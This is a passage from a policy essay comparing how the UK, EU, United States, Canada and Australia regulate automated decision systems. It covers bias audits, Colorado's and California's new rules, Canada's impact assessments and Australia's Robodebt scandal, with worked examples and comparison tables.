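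A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Organisations judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. R07's nine seconds would be as much of a problem for a British council as for the invented city, but the consequences would be milder because the council would owe the claimant safeguards, whereas under the EU rule the decision might be unlawful from the start.

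The most useful British guidance on explanations, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is older than these articles. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published it in 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, including explanations of the reasons for a result, its fairness, and who was responsible for developing and managing the system. The guidance isn't binding, but an organisation that followed it would tell claimants whom to hold responsible for a choice, which neither Article 86 nor the Dun & Bradstreet judgment clearly requires.

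British equality law can also require tests. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but the police still had their own duty to investigate. A public body therefore can't use a manufacturer's secrecy as a reason not to test a model it buys.

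The public can see more through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools. The UK government publishes the completed records online. The template has fields for the tool's owner, its purpose, the process it replaced, human review and the alternatives considered. Annex IV has no equivalent of that last field, where an honest answer would reveal the kind of choice that entry 2 records.

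Departments have been slow to fill in the template. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024 but had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and doesn't bind local councils. A freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, revealed in 2024 that the welfare department's own analysis had found disparities by age, disability and nationality in a model that selects claims for fraud checks.

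### Too much paperwork or too little disclosure?

Companies complain that these duties cost a lot and achieve little. EU legislators partly agreed in 2026, accepting in the recitals to the amending regulation that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for technical documentation.

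In 2021, the Commission estimated that complying with the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 or more, which could well stop a small firm from entering the market. Paperwork can also be worthless, as some platforms' statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act were.

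Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they already had the right to ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

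Both complaints are largely right, and they have the same cause. Under the AI Act, a developer pays to document its target, reasons and assumptions for a regulator who may never read the file. The people with most reason to read it, such as claimants and their advisers, instead get an explanation of their own case. Shortening the file would help the developer without helping them.

Publishing one page that states the target, the alternatives, the reasons and the expected effect on each group would do more, and a careful developer has already worked all of this out. Concerns about fraud and trade secrets give some reason to withhold exact thresholds and weights, but very little reason to withhold a statement that the city looks for payment errors of any size because it also wants to find people it has underpaid. That statement would hardly help anyone commit fraud, and claimants could raise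 it at a council meeting.

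## What rules in the United States, Canada and Australia require

NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts that four American agencies, including the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines asked employers for something close to that one page. They cover any method of choosing employees, so they apply to a model that ranks CVs as well as to a written exam.

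Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, employers should record how many people of each race, sex and ethnic group applied and how many were hired, then check for adverse impact, usually with the four-fifths rule. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer should be able to show that it is related to the job. One way is a study that compares applicants' scores with some measure of later success, such as sales. The employer must then document why it chose that measure, which alternative procedures it investigated, and how those alternatives would have affected each group.

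The hypothetical estate agency that trained its model on first-year sales would therefore have had to defend its target in writing. The guidelines require more documentation of rejected alternatives than the EU's Annex IV does, but only after an employer finds an adverse impact. The file stays with the employer unless a government agency or a court demands it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

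In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge a practice for its effects, whatever the employer intended. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office's main reason was that liability for effects alone pushes employers to consider race when hiring.

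The opinion would make these cases much harder for the person suing to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. The estate agency could then easily defend its use of first-year sales, because wanting sales is obviously rational. Retraining the model could still help the person suing prove both causation and the existence of an equally good alternative.

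The worry about pressure has some basis in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had passed, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. This is a good reason to compare targets before launch and to date the record, since a developer who changes the target before anyone has applied is in a safer position than one who discards a ranking afterwards.

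An opinion from this office guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, followed the opinion and removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, but it still requires selection methods to be job-related. The EEOC put repeal on its agenda, though National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that such an agenda only states what an agency intends. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has since gone to the White House for review. The guidelines therefore appear to remain in the EEOC's regulations in December 2026, but the agency is unlikely to enforce them. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact discrimination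 cases.

The underlying law hasn't changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that these provisions already set the right test for a CV-scoring model, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

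Since 1966, larger US employers have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the collection, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). This will make it harder to find out which employers to sue, because the reports helped investigators notice companies whose workforces looked very different from their competitors'. The reports were never a test of hiring software, since they covered only people with jobs and not those whom a model had rejected.

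### New York City's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish the 1978 comparison. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before use, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

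The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool simply accepts or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, and this can miss a serious disparity. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio at the point that matters is

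(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (80 ÷ 1,000) = 0.25

The audit does not examine the employer's decision to interview 100 people, what the tool predicts, or whether that prediction is relevant to the job. It also leaves out age and disability, and an auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. There is no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and keep using the tool, although doing so would risk a discrimination claim.

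The law's largest gap is its narrow scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other criteria can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone about that conclusion.

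For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit, but outsiders could not tell how many had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might not use such a tool. The researchers called this "null compliance".

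The city was also poorly placed to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Relying on complaints makes little sense here because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools never reached the right office. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, and the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

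### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad state law on these systems in 2024, but it never took effect. Businesses objected to its cost, and after a federal lawsuit the Attorney General said he wouldn't enforce it while the legislature worked on a replacement, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

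Colorado's legislature removed most of the duties that would have made anyone look for a value judgement. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* describes the change as a shift from prescriptive duties to transparency and consumer rights.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | Developers and deployers | Dropped, but ordinary discrimination law still applies |
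| Yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Account of how the developer tested for discrimination | Developers | Dropped |
| Description of intended uses, training data and known limits | Developers | Kept |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use | Whatever shows compliance, for at least three years |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons | The part the system played |
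| Review by a person | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give deployers the categories of training data, but doesn't require them to name or explain the target outcome. A company that builds a system only for its own use isn't a "developer" under the bill, so it doesn't have to give anyone this description. The records may include version numbers and lists of changes, so an investigator might find a lowered threshold there. But the bill doesn't require a log of the system's inputs and outputs in each case.

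If the invented city were in Colorado, the act might not apply to it. The act covers public benefits but exempts technology used for fraud prevention, and the scope of that exemption is unclear. The city could argue that it is exempt because its reviewers' screens show the words "suspected fraud", but a claimant could cite entry 2 of the design record, which shows that fraud was rejected as the target.

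The act gives companies a strong reason to keep design records anyway. If someone proves unlawful discrimination under Colorado's existing law, the court must divide the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. A contract in which one company promises to cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination is generally void. If a deployer chose its own threshold and the developer warned against it in writing, that warning would be evidence relevant to each company's share of the fault.

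Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's own duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before he sues. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### The argument over Colorado's draft rules

The Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. He published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. This would restore by regulation a requirement the legislature had removed. The August draft also extended duties to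 "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

Business groups object most to the test for whether the act covers a system. The act applies only if the system's output "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume material influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often reach the same answer as an accurate model.

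Crenshaw is right about the statistics, but the draft lets a deployer rebut the presumption with evidence from the time, such as proof that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Only the deployer can have that evidence, so it is reasonable to make the deployer produce it. The invented city would struggle to show that its reviewers examined substantial information, because they hurried through group B's flags.

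The Chamber also wants the state to confirm that programs applying fixed rules set by people, such as an eligibility cut-off, aren't covered, arguing that they involve no discretion. But the faulty benefits system that Citron studied in Colorado was a program of this kind.

Another dispute is about disclosing scores. The October draft treats a person's final score as personal data that they can ask to see. The Chamber warns that people could use disclosed scores to reconstruct a model. They could do this for a simple model by comparing the scores of people whose files differ in a single detail. A company would see this as a leaked trade secret, while a claimants' organisation would see it as a way to test outputs without the deployer's permission.

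Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asks for records, made during the review, of what a human reviewer considered. Thornhill also points out that an applicant told only that an employer used "employment information" has nothing to dispute. An applicant told that the system counted four months of experience against a required twelve can challenge the count or the requirement.

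Both disputes may matter less than timing. Business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Attorney General's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That statement isn't binding, but the office has only two-fifths of an employee for this work and could do little more.

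### California's privacy and employment rules

California has two sets of rules from two agencies, and they work quite differently.

Businesses must comply with the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care, but not to public benefits. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds them much narrower in scope than Colorado's act. They cover only businesses above certain sizes, and only systems that decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who meets this standard, but not by adding one who confirms a result in nine seconds.

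People can ask a covered business for the system's purpose, the parameters behind their result, and how the business used that result. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. An exception covers some hiring tools if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. Test results are the easiest way to defend a claim that a tool meets these conditions, so the exception gives employers a reason to test.

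The same agency requires a risk assessment that resembles a design record. The business must state its purpose and the system's logic, including the assumptions and limitations of that logic. It must also weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy and name the people who reviewed or approved the assessment. It has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment for systems already in use. The agency can demand the full document, but the people affected don't get to read it, and the business doesn't have to discuss the other targets it might have chosen.

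California's Civil Rights Council wrote the employment rules, which have applied since 1 October 2025. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including applicants' data, the results, and any data used to develop or customise a system for that employer. An expert needs these records to replay a decision, and they are part of what an expert needs to retrain a model.

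California's rules don't require anyone to test for bias. But in a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the test was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. A lawyer might otherwise advise a company not to test, since a bad result can become evidence against it, but under these rules the absence of a test can be evidence too. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it is probably in the worst position.

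### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's federal government sets stricter rules for its own automated decisions than for those of companies. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019, and the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, last revised it substantially in 2025. The directive applies when a federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision about someone, including by scoring or flagging cases.

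Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and publishes the result. Some questions are directly about value judgements. The department has to say why it wants to automate and whether it considered a process without automation, but it doesn't have to say which other targets it considered.

The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. The arithmetic contains a value judgement of its own. A department also earns points for safeguards, such as an audit trail and a log of the cases in which staff overruled the system. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it may take 15 per cent off its risk score. Suppose a system scores 55 per cent, which puts it on the third level (51 to 75 per cent). With the reduction, its score is

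0.85 × 55 = 46.75

and it drops to the second level. On the third level, a person must make the final decision, while on the second the software may do so alone. Somebody at the Treasury Board decided that good paperwork could make up for that much risk, and the decision applies to every department.

The directive also requires departments to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, and to monitor results afterwards. They must document the system's decisions and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached them. If a department buys proprietary software, it must secure the right to inspect and test it, which avoids the position South Wales Police was in. For riskier systems, outside experts review the plans and the department publishes at least a summary.

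Departments' compliance hasn't always been visible. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. The difference between these numbers doesn't measure non-compliance, because many of the tools make no decisions about people or are older than the directive. As in New York, outsiders can't tell a missing assessment from an unnecessary one. The government's own register, launched in November 2025 with more than 400 AI systems, should make the comparison easier.

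The directive doesn't cover provinces, cities or companies. A federal bill on private-sector AI died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Quebec gives individuals stronger rights than the federal government does. Since September 2023, anyone there subject to a fully automated decision by a business or public body has been able to ask for the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind it.

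### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's rules follow a well-documented failure. Between 2015 and 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme used tax records to claim that people on welfare had been overpaid. The tax office held yearly incomes, whereas benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the program often divided a person's income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. The program would work out

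26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

a fortnight, and calculate a debt for months in which the person had earned nothing. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

The choice to average incomes was explicit rather than hidden in an unreadable model. A royal commission found in July 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal left out both the averaging and the need to change the law. Officials had a record of the objection, but the ministers who approved the scheme didn't see it.

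The commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions in government. Agencies would explain in plain language that they use automation, and would open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted the idea, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but the consultation placed no obligations on agencies. In the meantime, under a government AI policy updated in December 2025, agencies should assess the impact of certain uses and keep an internal register, but the policy isn't legislation.

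A much smaller duty starts on 10 December 2026 under Australia's Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies and many companies. According to *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026), a guide for small businesses by the software firm leymish/labs, a privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information that programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they do something "substantially and directly related" to a person's decision. The last group includes decisions in which staff act on a program's score. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt, but clinics of any size are covered.

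Organisations don't have to explain how the software works. Under this rule, the agency behind Robodebt could have complied by writing that it used tax records to identify overpayments and decide whether people owed money. Readers would have learned that a program was involved, but not that it averaged people's annual income. The commission's proposal to open the business rules to experts would have been far more useful, because anyone who knows how welfare payments work can see what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26.

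Canada's directive comes closest to requiring all three kinds of evidence, though only from federal departments.

| Rule | Design record | Run-time log | Output test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US selection guidelines, 1978 (repeal proposed) | Reasons for the measure of success and alternatives investigated, if there is an adverse impact | Totals of applicants and hires by group | Comparison of selection rates | The employer, and agencies or courts on demand |
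| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | None | None | Yearly impact ratios by sex and race | The public, in summary |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Intended uses, training data and known limits, without reasons | No case log; other compliance records for three years | None | Deployers get the documentation; people get a notice and, after an adverse decision, a description |
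| California privacy rules (automated decisions from 1 January 2027) | Risk assessment with purpose, assumptions and approvers | None | None, but results help to justify the hiring exception | The agency on demand; people can ask about their own result |
| California employment rules (since October 2025) | Data used to develop or customise the system | Inputs and results, for four years | Optional, but counts as evidence | Courts and the state's civil rights agency |
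| Canada's federal directive (since 2019) | Impact assessment | Documented decisions | Bias tests before launch, monitoring afterwards | The public sees the assessment; people get an explanation |
| Quebec (since September 2023) | None | None | None | People can ask for the reasons and main factors in their own case |
| Australian Privacy Act (from 10 December 2026) | Kinds of data and decisions only | None | None | The public |
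| Australian framework for government (recommended in 2023) | Business rules and algorithms | Not settled | Audits by a monitoring body | Independent experts, and the public in plain language |
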